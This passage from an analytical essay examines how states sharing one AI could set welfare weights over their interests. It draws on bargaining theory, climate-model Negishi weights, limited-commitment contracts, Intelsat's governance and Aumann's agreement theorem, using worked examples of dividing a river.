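| Equal weights, gains from the deal scaled from 0 to 1 | 1.44 | 67.5% | 0.82 | 0.57 |

All six divisions are Pareto-optimal, yet Upland's share ranges from a tenth of the river to four fifths.

### Equal weights from best to worst

*Relative utilitarianism* assigns each party's worst option a utility of 0 and its best option a utility of 1, then adds the parties' utilities with equal weights. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived the rule from axioms in 1999. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) mentions the advantage that no party can overshadow the others by reporting enormous utilities. Doubling Upland's numbers would therefore have no effect.

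Peitler and Schlag give a simpler derivation, which starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum and adds anonymity, the requirement that the joint agent's ranking stay the same if the parties swapped preferences. Suppose one option gives Upland all the water and another gives it all to Lowland. Each option is the best for one state and the worst for the other, so with utilities scaled from 0 to 1, it gives one state 1 and the other 0. If the states swapped preferences, the two options would exchange utilities, but their ranking would have to stay the same, so the agent must be indifferent between them. The weighted sum equals Upland's weight for the first option and Lowland's weight for the second, so the two weights must be equal.

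Real menus may not contain two such extreme options. Peitler and Schlag therefore add them, which requires another axiom: adding an option must not change how the agent ranks the others if each party already had an option or lottery it liked exactly as much. The extreme options meet this condition because they give no party anything better than its best existing option or worse than its worst.

Anonymity is a strong requirement for states of very different sizes. Relative utilitarianism also assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important for every party. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. With only these two options to set the scale, each child's preferred option counts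 as 1 and the other as 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes a majority vote and the extra toys win four to one.

A wider scale solves this problem. If it includes conceivable outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one more toy counts for almost nothing and the cure ranks higher. Peitler and Schlag therefore offer two versions of the rule. They recommend scaling by the available options when parties bargain, and by everything possible in the setting when a government makes policy.

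But this rule requires someone to decide which options count as possible. Suppose the engineers note that the AI could also open all the gates at once, which would do nothing for Upland and would flood Lowland, giving Lowland a utility of −1. Neither state would choose this option, but Lowland's range now runs from −1 to 1, so rescaling halves the weight of Lowland's preferences. Upland's share of the water rises from 50 to 80 percent. Kenneth Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because of this kind of sensitivity, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency*.

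Gonczarowski and Segev scale each party's utility by its range over only the Pareto-optimal options. The flood then doesn't affect the scaling, because sharing the water is better for both states. They prove that the average loss in these scaled utilities, compared with the best available option, is the only measure of inefficiency that satisfies their six axioms, up to the choice of unit.

The scale of each state's utility still depends on which Pareto-optimal options the treaty allows. Suppose the states add a clause that Upland may never receive more than half the river. Upland's utility can now range from 0 to 0.71, and Lowland's only from 0.71 to 1. Rescaling both ranges to the same length more than doubles Lowland's relative weight, and the AI gives Upland 15 percent of the water. Upland's negotiators might have accepted the clause as harmless, since Upland was already getting half.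 States that choose this rescaling rule would do better to write the resulting weights into the treaty than to let the AI recalculate them whenever the options change.

### People or money

Weighting states by population reflects the idea that each person should count equally, wherever she lives. In the example, Lowland has three times as many people, so it gets three times the weight and 90 percent of the river. This makes sense only if a state's utility measures how well its average inhabitant lives. Sen's objection to Harsanyi applies here, since utilities derived from a government's choices between gambles may not measure that. A government that ignores its people would still get weight in proportion to their number.

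The main practical objection to population weights is that small, strong states can refuse them. Upland gets 0.32 under these weights and 0.35 from its own dam, so it would not sign.

Setting weights by contribution appeals to the states that would pay for the project. Upland puts up two thirds of the money and gets twice Lowland's weight, so it has good reason to join. Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would similarly distribute votes by share of equity. Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2016) give the idea a theoretical basis. They look for weights that make the ratio of contribution to return the same for every party. A party's contribution is the value of its initial goods to social welfare, and its return is the value of its final goods to itself. These weights coincide with *Negishi weights*, which economists use to describe competitive markets.

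The objection to weighting states by their contributions is that a state's ability to contribute depends on its wealth. A poor country with a great deal at stake would therefore have little weight in the AI's decisions.

### Weights from a bargain

States could instead negotiate over the policy itself and work out the weights afterward. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured from what the party would get without a deal. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the utilities without a deal, they maximize

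$$(U_A-d_A)(U_B-d_B)$$

At the best point on the Pareto frontier, no small move along the frontier can raise this product. A small move that changes the utilities by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ changes the product by approximately

$$(U_B-d_B)\,\Delta_A+(U_A-d_A)\,\Delta_B$$

which must therefore be zero. This is the same condition as for maximizing a weighted sum in which A's weight is B's gain and B's weight is A's gain. Dividing both by the product of the gains gives weights of $1/(U_A-d_A)$ and $1/(U_B-d_B)$. Each side's weight is thus inversely proportional to its own gain.

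In the example, Upland gains 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 and Lowland gains 0.60, so the weights are in the ratio 1/0.45 to 1/0.60, or 4 to 3. An AI with those weights gives Upland 64 percent of the water, the same share as in Nash's solution.

Nash's solution doesn't require a common scale. If Upland doubles all its utilities, its gain doubles and its implied weight halves, so the agreement stays the same. But *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that the product Nash's solution maximizes depends on where each party's zero is, unlike a utilitarian sum. The states therefore have to argue about what would happen if the talks failed, because that outcome sets the zeros.

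If Upland found a better site and could get 0.70 from its own dam, its share under Nash's solution would rise from 64 to 82 percent. A state that expects to bargain this way therefore has a reason to improve its alternative to a deal first. For states negotiating over a joint AI, that alternative may be a rival AI, and a head start on one would improve their terms. That incentive undermines the purpose of sharing, which was to avoid a race.

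The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, also starts from what each party would get without a deal. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Upland could gain at most 0.65, and Lowland could gain at most 0.94 if Upland got just enough to stay. Each gets about 66.5 percent of its maximum gain.

Peitler and Schlag object that neither solution could come from an arbitrator who ranks options by expected utility. When only one party can have the prize, as in Diamond's example, both solutions choose an even coin toss over giving the prize to either party outright, but an expected-utility agent can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. They propose applying relative utilitarianism only to the options that both parties like at least as much as no deal. This maximizes the sum of the parties' gains, each measured as a fraction of that party's largest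 possible gain, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky make those fractions equal. Upland then gets 73 percent of its largest possible gain and Lowland 61 percent, a slightly higher total than 66.5 percent each.

The states can use Nash's solution once, during the negotiations, and then give the AI fixed weights of 4 to 3. The AI then doesn't have to rank policies by Nash's product itself, which would have made the objection serious. If those weights leave several policies tied, the treaty can specify which one to follow. However, the weights reflect one bargain, and a new bargain over a second river could imply different ones.

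### How climate models weigh nations

Economists have been putting weights on the utilities of whole regions for decades, in models used to advise on climate policy. One of the best known is RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced in 1996 and which combines a model of the world economy with a simple model of the climate. In the 2011 version, as *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) describes it, a central planner chooses every region's policy to maximize one weighted sum of regional welfare, which has the same form as Harsanyi's sum.

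In RICE, people everywhere have the same utility function, and an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. If all people had equal weight, a planner who could move money freely would take from rich regions and give to poor ones until incomes were equal. The modelers thought such transfers politically unrealistic. They also wanted a single carbon price for the world, because that cuts emissions at the lowest cost in money.

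They got both by using weights that came from a theorem of the economist Takashi Negishi. In 1960 he proved that the outcome of a competitive market also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to the value of an extra dollar to that person. In RICE, the weight of a person with consumption *c* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{u'(c)}=c^{1.5}$$

where $u'(c)$ is the extra utility from one more dollar. Someone who consumes four times as much as another person gets one eighth as much utility from a dollar, so the model gives that person's utility eight times the weight. After weighting, a dollar counts the same everywhere, and the planner gains nothing by moving it.

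*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how modelers compute the weights. They first run the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions. They then use each region's consumption in each period to calculate the weights that would make a dollar count equally in every region. Finally, they run the model again with those weights fixed.

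Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, found that the United States' weight in 2025 is about 70 times Africa's. By the formula above, this corresponds to a 17-fold difference in consumption per person.

Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and again with equal weight on each person, which amounts to weighting regions by population. He allowed no transfers between regions. With equal weights, he first required a single global carbon price and then let the price differ by region. The main runs discount future utility by 1.5 percent a year.

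| | Negishi weights | Equal weight per person, one world price | Equal weight per person, regional prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025, per ton of CO<sub>2</sub> | $25 | $29 | $5 in Africa to $338 in the United States |
| Total industrial emissions, compared with Negishi weights | – | 5% lower | 21% lower |
| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |
| Peak warming if the discount rate is 0.1% | 1.84°C | 1.73°C | 1.59°C |

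Changing the weights raises the single world price by only about 15 percent. The effect is much larger when prices can differ between regions, because the planner then assigns most of the cuts to rich regions. The three poorest regions emit more than they would under Negishi weights, but the extra cuts elsewhere outweigh this. Rich regions lose overall, although every region consumes more after 2150 because climate change does less damage. The discount rate, which is a weight on future people, matters more than either change. Lowering it to 0.1 percent quadruples the Negishi price to $100.

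Equal weights don't always lead to a stricter policy. In a model with two regions, Lang proved that equal weights raise the single price only if the poorer region wants a higher price than the richer one. In RICE, Africa's ideal world price for 2025 is $64 a ton, compared with $30 for the United States and $7 for Russia. Africa has the greatest damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang removed Africa from the equally weighted sum, peak warming went back to 3.00°C.

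He also showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is an average of the regions' ideal prices weighted by wealth, and the equal-weight price is approximately an average weighted by population. He compared the first to "one dollar, one vote" and the second to "one person, one vote". The climate modeler Alan Manne had already described Negishi weights as each region's "dollar voting rights".

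Stanton mainly criticizes models with these weights for treating human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. She also finds the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar as worth less to richer people when comparing generations, but the weights cancel this effect when comparing regions today. Since future generations are assumed to be richer, the effect is a reason to delay expensive emissions cuts. She notes that most people who use the results have never heard of the weights, because modelers describe them in technical terms such as equalizing the shadow price of capital.

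Defenders reply that the weights were never meant as ethical judgments. Nordhaus has written that if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic", a way to calculate what markets would do. Klaus Keller and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare, but argued that without Negishi weights, the much larger problem of underdevelopment would overshadow the climate problem.

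The first defense works for a forecast but not for an AI that acts on the weighted sum, because whatever the AI maximizes is its ethics in practice. Lang's method is a good answer to the second defense. If large transfers are politically impossible, the modeler can forbid them directly and leave the weights alone. A treaty could do the same by prohibiting a shared AI from moving wealth between members without permission. With Negishi weights, the AI would also leave wealth where it is, but would discount the poorer members' welfare in every other decision, such as whose floods to prevent first.

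RICE has another flaw that matters for a shared AI. Negishi's original weights stay the same over time, but RICE recalculates them for each period so that a dollar always counts equally across regions. David Anthoff and colleagues showed in 2021 that this distorts the regions' choices between present and future consumption, and that the resulting policy is not Pareto-optimal, although the modelers wanted an efficient one. Two states sharing an AI lose in a similar way when they take turns having the most weight.

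### How long a head start lasts

If the weights are fixed, a state that negotiates a 3-to-1 advantage at the start will still have it in the fiftieth year. The same is true of an AI with pooled beliefs.

With shifting weights, the ratio of two states' weights at any time is their starting ratio multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. The starting ratio is fixed, but the likelihood ratio can grow without limit. Suppose the true chance of a yes is 60 percent, and the state that says 50 percent starts with three times the weight of the state that says 60. The more accurate state typically catches up after about 55 observations and leads by 100 to 1 after about 283, compared with 230 from an equal start. If the states instead said 75 and 25 percent, and 75 was right, the more accurate state would typically catch up after about two observations. The same process gradually removes any advantage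 that a state gained by inflating the scale of its utilities.

The starting weights still matter in several cases. If both states have the same beliefs, the weights never change. A state that starts with no weight can never gain any. The starting weights matter most in the AI's first decisions, some of which may be irreversible. A state that holds most of the weight in the first year could have the AI build a dam that floods the other state's best land, and the other state could not recover the land by gaining weight later.

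Shifting weights could also make the starting weights easier to negotiate, because each state expects its own share to grow. Suppose Lowland is offered only a quarter of the weight. It believes that three years in four will be dry, so it expects to make up the difference in about two years and may accept. Upland is just as confident of rain, so it would accept a quarter for the same reason. But if the state that takes the smaller share has the wrong forecast, it would lose more weight instead of catching up.

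## Would states keep an agreement that turns against them?

An AI with shifting weights may eventually do almost nothing for one of the states, whatever starting weights they agree on. This happens to Lowland after eight wet years out of ten. No court can force Lowland to accept this. It can recall its engineers, tamper with the rain gauges whose readings keep lowering its weight, or demand new terms while it builds its own AI.

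Critch and Russell think negotiators might reach more agreements if they made the bets in a contract explicit, provided that the parties still uphold the contract after the bets are over. Their theorem doesn't cover what happens if a party stops upholding it. In their model, the owners choose a policy and then step aside. Critch and Russell leave the case where owners keep some control over the running system to future work.

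A losing state may stay in the agreement for a while if it still believes its original forecast. If Lowland still thinks that three years in four will be dry, it expects to draw level with Upland in about 12 years, and a patient government might wait. Once Lowland concludes that its forecast was wrong, it no longer expects to catch up, so a state may have the most reason to leave after it admits its mistake.

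### How much it takes to keep a partner

Economists call this problem *limited commitment*, meaning that a contract would benefit all the parties but any of them can leave at any time. Much of the theory is about villages, where households help each other through bad harvests without written contracts. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) works out the best such arrangement for two households. A household that breaks it loses its neighbor's help from then on, and may also suffer a direct penalty, such as a reprimand from the village council.

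The same reasoning works for two states that agree on all the probabilities. Suppose that each year a fair coin decides which state harvests 10 units of grain and which harvests 2. Both have logarithmic utility, and an AI with equal weights splits the 12 units evenly. The lucky state has to hand over 4 units, which costs it ln 10 − ln 6 ≈ 0.511 in utility that year. In return, sharing gives it 0.294 more utility in an average later year than it would get alone. If its discount factor is δ and there are no other penalties, it stays as long as

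$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 0.294\;\ge\;0.511$$

which requires a δ of at least 0.63 or so. If luck changes only once a decade, so that each coin toss settles ten harvests, 0.63 is the discount factor for a whole decade. That corresponds to about 0.96 a year, which is a lot to ask of a government that faces elections.

Less patient states can still share some of their grain. With a δ of 0.5, the AI can keep the lucky state in the agreement by letting it have 7.8 units instead of 6. Under logarithmic utility, a state's share of the grain equals its share of the weight, so this raises the lucky state's weight from 50 to 65 percent. The state is then indifferent between staying and leaving, and any further increase would only reduce the insurance. Its weight stays at 65 percent if it is lucky again next year, and the weights switch if the other state is lucky instead.

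Ligon and his coauthors proved that the efficient contract always works like this. Each situation has a range of relative weights at which neither party would leave. The contract keeps last year's weights if they lie within that range, and otherwise moves them only to the nearest edge of the range. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that sufficiently patient parties end up sharing their risks fully, but that for less patient ones the efficient contract always leaves some risk unshared.

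Data from Indian villages give the theory some support. The economist Robert Townsend found that households in three villages shared much of their risk, but that their consumption still depended on their own incomes. Ligon and colleagues used the same data and found that their model predicted consumption better than a model of full insurance did. Their model explained how consumption responded to income, but it explained less well which households consumed most, because richer households consumed less than it predicted.

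Villagers can expect to deal with each other for generations, and the theory relies on that. If everyone knew which harvest was the last, nobody would share it, so nobody would have a reason to share the one before, and so on back to the first. Direct penalties can prevent this. Without them, if an AI made one decisive choice, such as where to build the only dam, the losing state would have no reason to stay in the agreement.

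### Accuracy and leverage

In the harvest example, neither state predicted better than the other. The lucky state gained weight because leaving was a viable option for it. Limited commitment gives more weight to states with bargaining leverage, whereas Critch and Russell's rule gives more weight to states that predict accurately.

Marcet and Marimon (1998), in *Recursive Contracts*, gave a general formula for weights of this kind. At time *t*, the weight of state *j* is

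$$w_j+\mu_j(t)$$

where $w_j$ is its starting weight. The second term starts at zero and grows each time the AI has to offer the state more to keep it. The increase stays in the formula, so the state gets somewhat more for many years instead of one large payment.

The AI therefore has to remember its past concessions. If it planned afresh each year, it would have reason to reset $\mu_j$ to zero, because the state it promised to reward has already stayed. Marcet and Marimon use "full commitment" to mean that the planner never does this. Having to remember concessions also complicates inspection, because inspectors would need a record of every promise as well as the original formula. In the version of the paper they published two decades later (Marcet and Marimon 2019), the usual step-by-step planning method fails for such contracts, but a modified method works once the planner treats its promises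 as part of its current situation.

Rewarding states for leverage gives them a bad incentive to seek more of it. Ligon and colleagues note that a new way to store grain can make households worse off overall, because it makes life outside the arrangement more comfortable. A right to take a copy of the shared AI on leaving could harm states in the same way. A half-built rival system would also give its owner more weight throughout the agreement, as well as better terms in the first negotiations. Kill switches like those in Forethought's proposal could be even worse, since a state that can stop the AI for everyone can demand more than a state that can only leave.

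When the parties also disagree about facts, accuracy and leverage both affect the weights. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015) combines the two in a model of investors who can abandon their contracts and live on their own incomes. An investor's weight follows Bayes' rule, as in Critch and Russell's theorem, until it would fall below the lowest weight at which that investor would stay. The efficient contract then sets it at that minimum. Investors with inaccurate beliefs therefore always keep something, whereas in the markets that Sandroni and others studied, they eventually lost everything.

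Beker and Espino wanted to explain patterns in stock returns, but their rule would suit a shared AI too. In their model the minimum weight depends on circumstances. For simplicity, suppose it is always 20 percent for both Upland and Lowland, so the odds can never exceed 4 to 1. After eight wet years in a row, unrestricted weights would favor Upland by 6,561 to 1, and after one dry year they would still favor it by 2,187 to 1. With the minimum, the odds are 4 to 1 after the wet years and 4 to 3 after one dry year. A second dry year puts Lowland ahead by 9 to 4. Lowland can therefore recover quickly, but Upland gets little credit for having been right for so long.

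### What a floor costs

In the cake example, suppose the loser of the bet on the color will leave unless she can still expect a utility of at least 10. The robot can satisfy her by tossing a fair coin after it has seen the cake. If the coin lands heads, the robot settles the bet, and if it lands tails, the robot cuts the cake in half. This protection lowers the utility that Alice and Bob each expect at the start from 27 to 23.5.

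More generally, the robot can guarantee the loser an expected utility of *f* by cutting the cake in half with probability *f*/20. Going by their own forecasts, each owner then expects 27 − 0.35*f* at the start, so the guarantee lowers the utility they expect. An outsider who thought red and green equally likely would put each owner's expected utility at 15 + 0.25*f*, and would therefore see the guarantee as a gain.

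| Once the robot knows the color, it | Winner expects | Loser expects | Each expects at the start | Each would expect at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always settles the bet | 30 | 0 | 27 | 15 |
| settles the bet half the time | 25 | 10 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| always cuts the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A treaty should set such a floor on outcomes rather than weights. The robot gives the winner the whole cake whenever the winner has more than two thirds of the weight, so a contract that guaranteed the loser 30 percent of the weight would still leave her with nothing. If it guaranteed her 35 percent, she would always get half the cake, which would eliminate the bet. At exactly one third, both divisions score equally for the robot, so the contract has to require it to toss the coin.

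The coin also creates a new problem, because if it lands heads, the loser gets nothing and has the same reason to leave as before. A guaranteed slice is safer. As long as each further slice is worth less than the one before, a quarter of the cake is worth at least 10 to the loser, and the other three quarters are worth at least 25 to the winner. This works for goods that states can divide, such as water, but not for a single dam site.

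### Brakes, money, deposits and reviews

Another way to protect a losing state is to limit how far the weights can move in one year, though this delays the loss without preventing it. If the odds could at most double or halve each year, eight wet years out of ten would still leave Upland ahead by 64 to 1, instead of 729 to 1.

A limit of this kind can also favor the wrong state. Suppose a catastrophic flood has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. Lowland says 10 percent and Upland says 1 percent. In a year without a flood, the odds move toward Upland by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. In a flood year, they should move toward Lowland by a factor of 10, but the limit caps the factor at 2. If the states start with equal weights and ten floods occur in a century, Lowland should end up ahead by almost 2 million to 1. With the limit, Upland ends up ahead by about 5 to 1, even though Lowland's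 forecast was right. States that warn of rare disasters would be foolish to accept such a rule. A better rule would slow every movement in the same proportion, for example by using the square root of each factor. Lowland would then lead by about 1,400 to 1.

The states could also bet money on their factual disagreements and leave the weights fixed. Critch and Russell mention two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The loser pays $100 but keeps the same say in everything else. Upland and Lowland could likewise bet on rainfall, and either could stop when it had lost enough. A bad forecaster would then keep its influence over the AI, so betting seems the best option for ordinary disagreements about facts. It works less well when the stakes are things that money can't replace, and a rich state can afford bigger bets than a poor one.

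The loser of a money bet may refuse to pay, so both states would have to deposit their stakes with someone they trust. Deposits can also help enforce the main agreement. Ligon and colleagues proved that parties can sustain even full insurance if the direct penalties for leaving are high enough, and they mention that households might post a bond. In the cake example, suppose the loser could get 10 by leaving. If leaving also meant forfeiting a deposit worth slightly more than 10, she would stay, and the robot could settle the bet in full. Alice and Bob would each expect 27 again. The deposit avoids the loss in expected value that a floor causes, but it does so by making a bad result harder to escape.

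A threat to end all cooperation is less convincing than a deposit, because after a quarrel both states would gain from resuming cooperation. Ligon and colleagues describe a more credible punishment, in which the parties keep cooperating but on the terms that give the deserter the least it would accept. The other party has no reason to soften these terms, because they are the best it can get.

Many treaties schedule a review, but reviews work poorly for agreements that include bets. If either owner could demand equal weights after seeing the cake, the robot would cut it in half whatever its color, and each owner would expect only 20. If changes needed everyone's consent, the winner of the bet would refuse. A review can still help if it covers only future forecasts. Lowland could then replace its rain forecast with a better one, which would stop further losses without undoing earlier results.

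### Shares that moved at Intelsat

Designing agreements that rival states will keep is hard even for experts. Critch told Filan that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling worked on protocols for nuclear disarmament during the Cold War and, by their own account, failed. Intelsat was more successful, though the stakes were much lower. Its members accepted a formula that changed their shares over time, and they remained free to leave.

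They began with interim arrangements in 1964 and replaced them with a permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. Each member state, or a telecommunications company it named, held an investment share equal to its percentage of the members' total use of the satellites. Members that made little or no use of them held a minimum share. The shares determined how much capital each holder had to supply.

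Several rules kept the largest investor from controlling everything. In the Assembly of Parties, where governments discussed general policy, each state had one vote, and matters of substance needed two thirds of the votes cast. On the Board of Governors, voting power depended on investment, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Members could also amend the operating agreement against a large investor's wishes. An amendment approved by 85 percent of the signatories, however small their shares, bound everyone who had not withdrawn.

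Comsat, the company that represented the United States in Intelsat, held a share of about 61 percent in 1964 and roughly a fifth by the late 1990s. The United States was still a member in 2001, when Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company.

So a leading state can tolerate a formula that steadily reduces its control. But Intelsat's formula did not reduce the service that the United States received. All users paid the same rate for the same type of use, and members with smaller shares had to contribute less capital. A state that loses weight in an AI's objective, by contrast, gets less of what it wants. Intelsat's shares also depended on traffic, which members could measure and partly control, and not on whose beliefs were right, so no government lost votes for making a bad forecast.

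Intelsat had limited power over members that wanted their own satellites. Its Assembly could only make recommendations about a planned separate system, so the shared system had to stay attractive to members. That is easier with a telephone network, which becomes more useful as more countries join, than with an AI that could give one state an advantage over its partners.

### An AI that no owner can stop

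The states could try to avoid all these devices by building an AI that none of them could stop or change. It would settle every bet whatever the loser did, so Alice and Bob could each expect 27 without a deposit.

Such an AI would be bound by the agreement, but the states that own it would not. As Critch and Russell point out, principals usually still live in the world where their agent acts. Lowland would still have engineers and an army, and it could build another AI. To keep Lowland from sabotaging the dam, the shared AI would need power over Lowland itself, which is much more than control of a river.

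A fully binding agreement would also make mistakes permanent. At even odds, the fully binding bet is the worst of the three arrangements in the table, worth 15 to each owner. It looks best to Alice and Bob because each is sure that the other is wrong. A state that signed because of a bad forecast could not leave when it discovered the error. Owners also could not correct a state's utility function if the engineers had written it incorrectly.

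States can't know at the start which of them will turn out to be wrong, so each has reason to want an exit that is expensive but possible. Suppose a state forfeits a deposit worth 20 if it leaves, and loses 3 a year if it stays after the terms have turned against it. If it doesn't discount the future, it will stay when it expects the bad terms to last six years and leave when it expects seven. A deposit of that size would keep states in the agreement through a run of bad luck without trapping any of them permanently.

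Leaving the agreement does a state little good after the AI has built a dam and flooded a valley. The treaty could require each state's consent at the time of any irreversible action, even if the AI decides everything else alone. This requirement would protect a state that has lost most of its weight, but it would also let either state block a dam that would benefit both.

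## Would states go on disagreeing about the facts?

Floors, deposits and exit fees would matter much less if Upland and Lowland agreed about the rain before they signed. An AI with shifting weights would then act the same as one with fixed weights, pooling would change nothing, and neither state would want to bet on the weather.

Agreement that comes after the AI has started work does less. The weights stop moving, but they stay wherever the earlier observations left them.

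### Why talking might be enough

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people can't go on disagreeing about the probability of an event if they have a *common prior* and their current probabilities are *common knowledge*. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information. (This prior comes before the one a state holds when the AI starts, which already reflects everything the state has learned.) Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

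To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Upland puts the event's probability at 70 percent and Lowland puts it at 40. Upland may have received any of several private reports, but every report consistent with the common knowledge must lead it to 70 percent, or its figure would not be common knowledge. The average over those reports is therefore also 70 percent, which is the probability the common prior gives the event given only the common knowledge. The same reasoning about Lowland's reports gives 40 percent, but one prior can't give the event two different probabilities on the same information.

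Two states can know each other's figures and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's counterexample, a dam has cracked in one of four equally likely places, and it will leak if the crack is in place 1 or place 4. Upland's sensor shows only whether the crack is in the first two places or the last two, and Lowland's shows only whether it is in place 4. Suppose the crack is in place 1. Upland then puts the chance of a leak at one half, Lowland puts it at one third, and each can work out the other's figure. But Lowland doesn't know that Upland can do this, because Lowland can't rule out place 3, and if the crack were there, Upland couldn't tell whether Lowland put the chance at one third or was certain of a leak.

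If the states announce their figures, they end up agreeing. When Lowland says one third, everyone learns that the crack isn't in place 4. Upland then repeats its one half. If the crack were in place 3, Upland would have changed its figure to zero, so Lowland rules out place 3 as well and moves to one half. Neither state has to share its readings, which might appeal to intelligence agencies, but each has to know what the other's sensor can detect and trust the other to report honestly. Trust is a problem when the weights shift, because a state can gain by misreporting its beliefs, as Alice did with the cake.

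Harsanyi defended the common prior in 1968, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, noting that people who respect each other do in fact "disagree heartily", which might count against Harsanyi's view. But he didn't consider this conclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may also ignore information they find unpleasant.

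Even with a common prior, states may go on disagreeing. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions that the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem relies on but its usual statement omits. One is that the parties have common knowledge of which prior they share. Another is that they have common knowledge that each updates on it by the standard rule.

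### Why it often isn't

Critch told Filan that both of the theorem's conditions fail badly in real life. On a scale where the theorem requires a 1, he thought people might reach 0.3. People differ in their genes, culture and education, which shape their beliefs long before they meet anyone who thinks differently.

Critch also doubted that people who disagree have common knowledge of what they disagree about. Suppose two people argue over whether people should have privacy from AI systems. They discuss what "privacy" means, narrow the dispute to whether people without it will end up distressed, and stop there, still disagreeing. Perhaps one counts a slight sweat as distress and the other doesn't. In his experience, talking longer always reveals some confusion or difference in information that neither side had noticed.

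This is a good argument against relying on Aumann's theorem, but it also applies to Critch's own theorem. That theorem also requires the principals' starting beliefs to be common knowledge, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. In the cake example, Alice's and Bob's starting beliefs are common knowledge, so a private glimpse of the cake can't explain why they disagree. If both reason correctly and know this about each other, they must have started from different priors. But two states that disagree only because they have different secret files should compare what they know before they bet.

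Filan suggested that people can also improve how they reason, so parties from different cultures might settle a dispute by argument even when new observations would not settle it. Critch replied that someone who revises a prior in this way has become a different Bayesian agent. That may well happen in good negotiations, but neither theorem covers it.

### What shared evidence can settle

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that parties with different priors will come to agree if they watch the same events for long enough. They must first agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. One party may think an event very unlikely, as long as neither rules out an event the other considers possible.

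QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in an online economics series, gives a proof that tracks the same quantity as the AI's weights. Let $Z_n$ be Lowland's likelihood divided by Upland's after *n* observations. By Upland's own beliefs, this ratio is as likely to rise as to fall in the sense that its expected next value equals its present one. A ratio that behaves like this and can't go below zero must eventually settle at some limit $Z_\infty$, and the limit is positive if the states agree on what is possible. Now let $d_n$ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two states give to any statement about the future. Then

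$$d_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}^{\text{Upland}}\big[\,|Z_\infty-Z_n|\,\big]}{2Z_n}$$

where Upland's expectation takes the first *n* observations into account. As the ratio settles, the numerator shrinks to zero and the denominator doesn't, so the gap closes.

For a shared AI, this means the weights stop changing once the states agree about the future, but they need not return to their starting values. In the lecture's main example, a skeptic initially gives a coin an 11 percent chance of landing heads and an optimist gives it 89 percent, but both are open to any figure. The coin lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. By then the optimist's likelihood is 59 times the skeptic's, and the ratio is approaching a limit of $(0.65/0.35)^7$, or about 76. If these were two states with equal starting weights, they would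 end up agreeing almost completely about the coin, but the optimist would permanently have about 76 times the skeptic's weight.

Full agreement can also take a long time. Even after those 600 tosses, the two differ by 23 percentage points in the probability they assign to heads making up more than about 64 percent of all tosses in the long run. The lecture also simulates 80 coins whose biases follow the skeptic's own beliefs, and the average $d_n$ is still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. A dam that yields one useful observation a year would not last long enough to provide that many.

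If states don't learn from the evidence, their forecasts never merge. Suppose Upland keeps putting the chance of a wet year at 75 percent and Lowland at 25 percent, whatever the weather has been. Each is certain that the long-run share of wet years will match its own figure, so each rules out the future that the other considers certain. One state's weight can then grow without limit relative to the other's, whereas in the coin example the ratio stopped at 76 to 1.

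Forecasts that grow closer with every observation may not merge either, if the gap shrinks too slowly. In another of QuantEcon's examples, two parties predict a series of noisy readings. Their forecasts merge if their predictions for the *m*-th reading differ by $2/m$ standard deviations, but never merge if they differ by $2/\sqrt{m}$, although that difference also shrinks to zero.

### Same readings, different conclusions

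The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns forecasts of what the parties will observe. States often care more about things they can observe only indirectly, such as whether a neighbor has a secret weapons program or whether an AI system is dangerous. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that disagreement about such things can last forever, even if everyone sees the same evidence and is almost certain how to interpret it.

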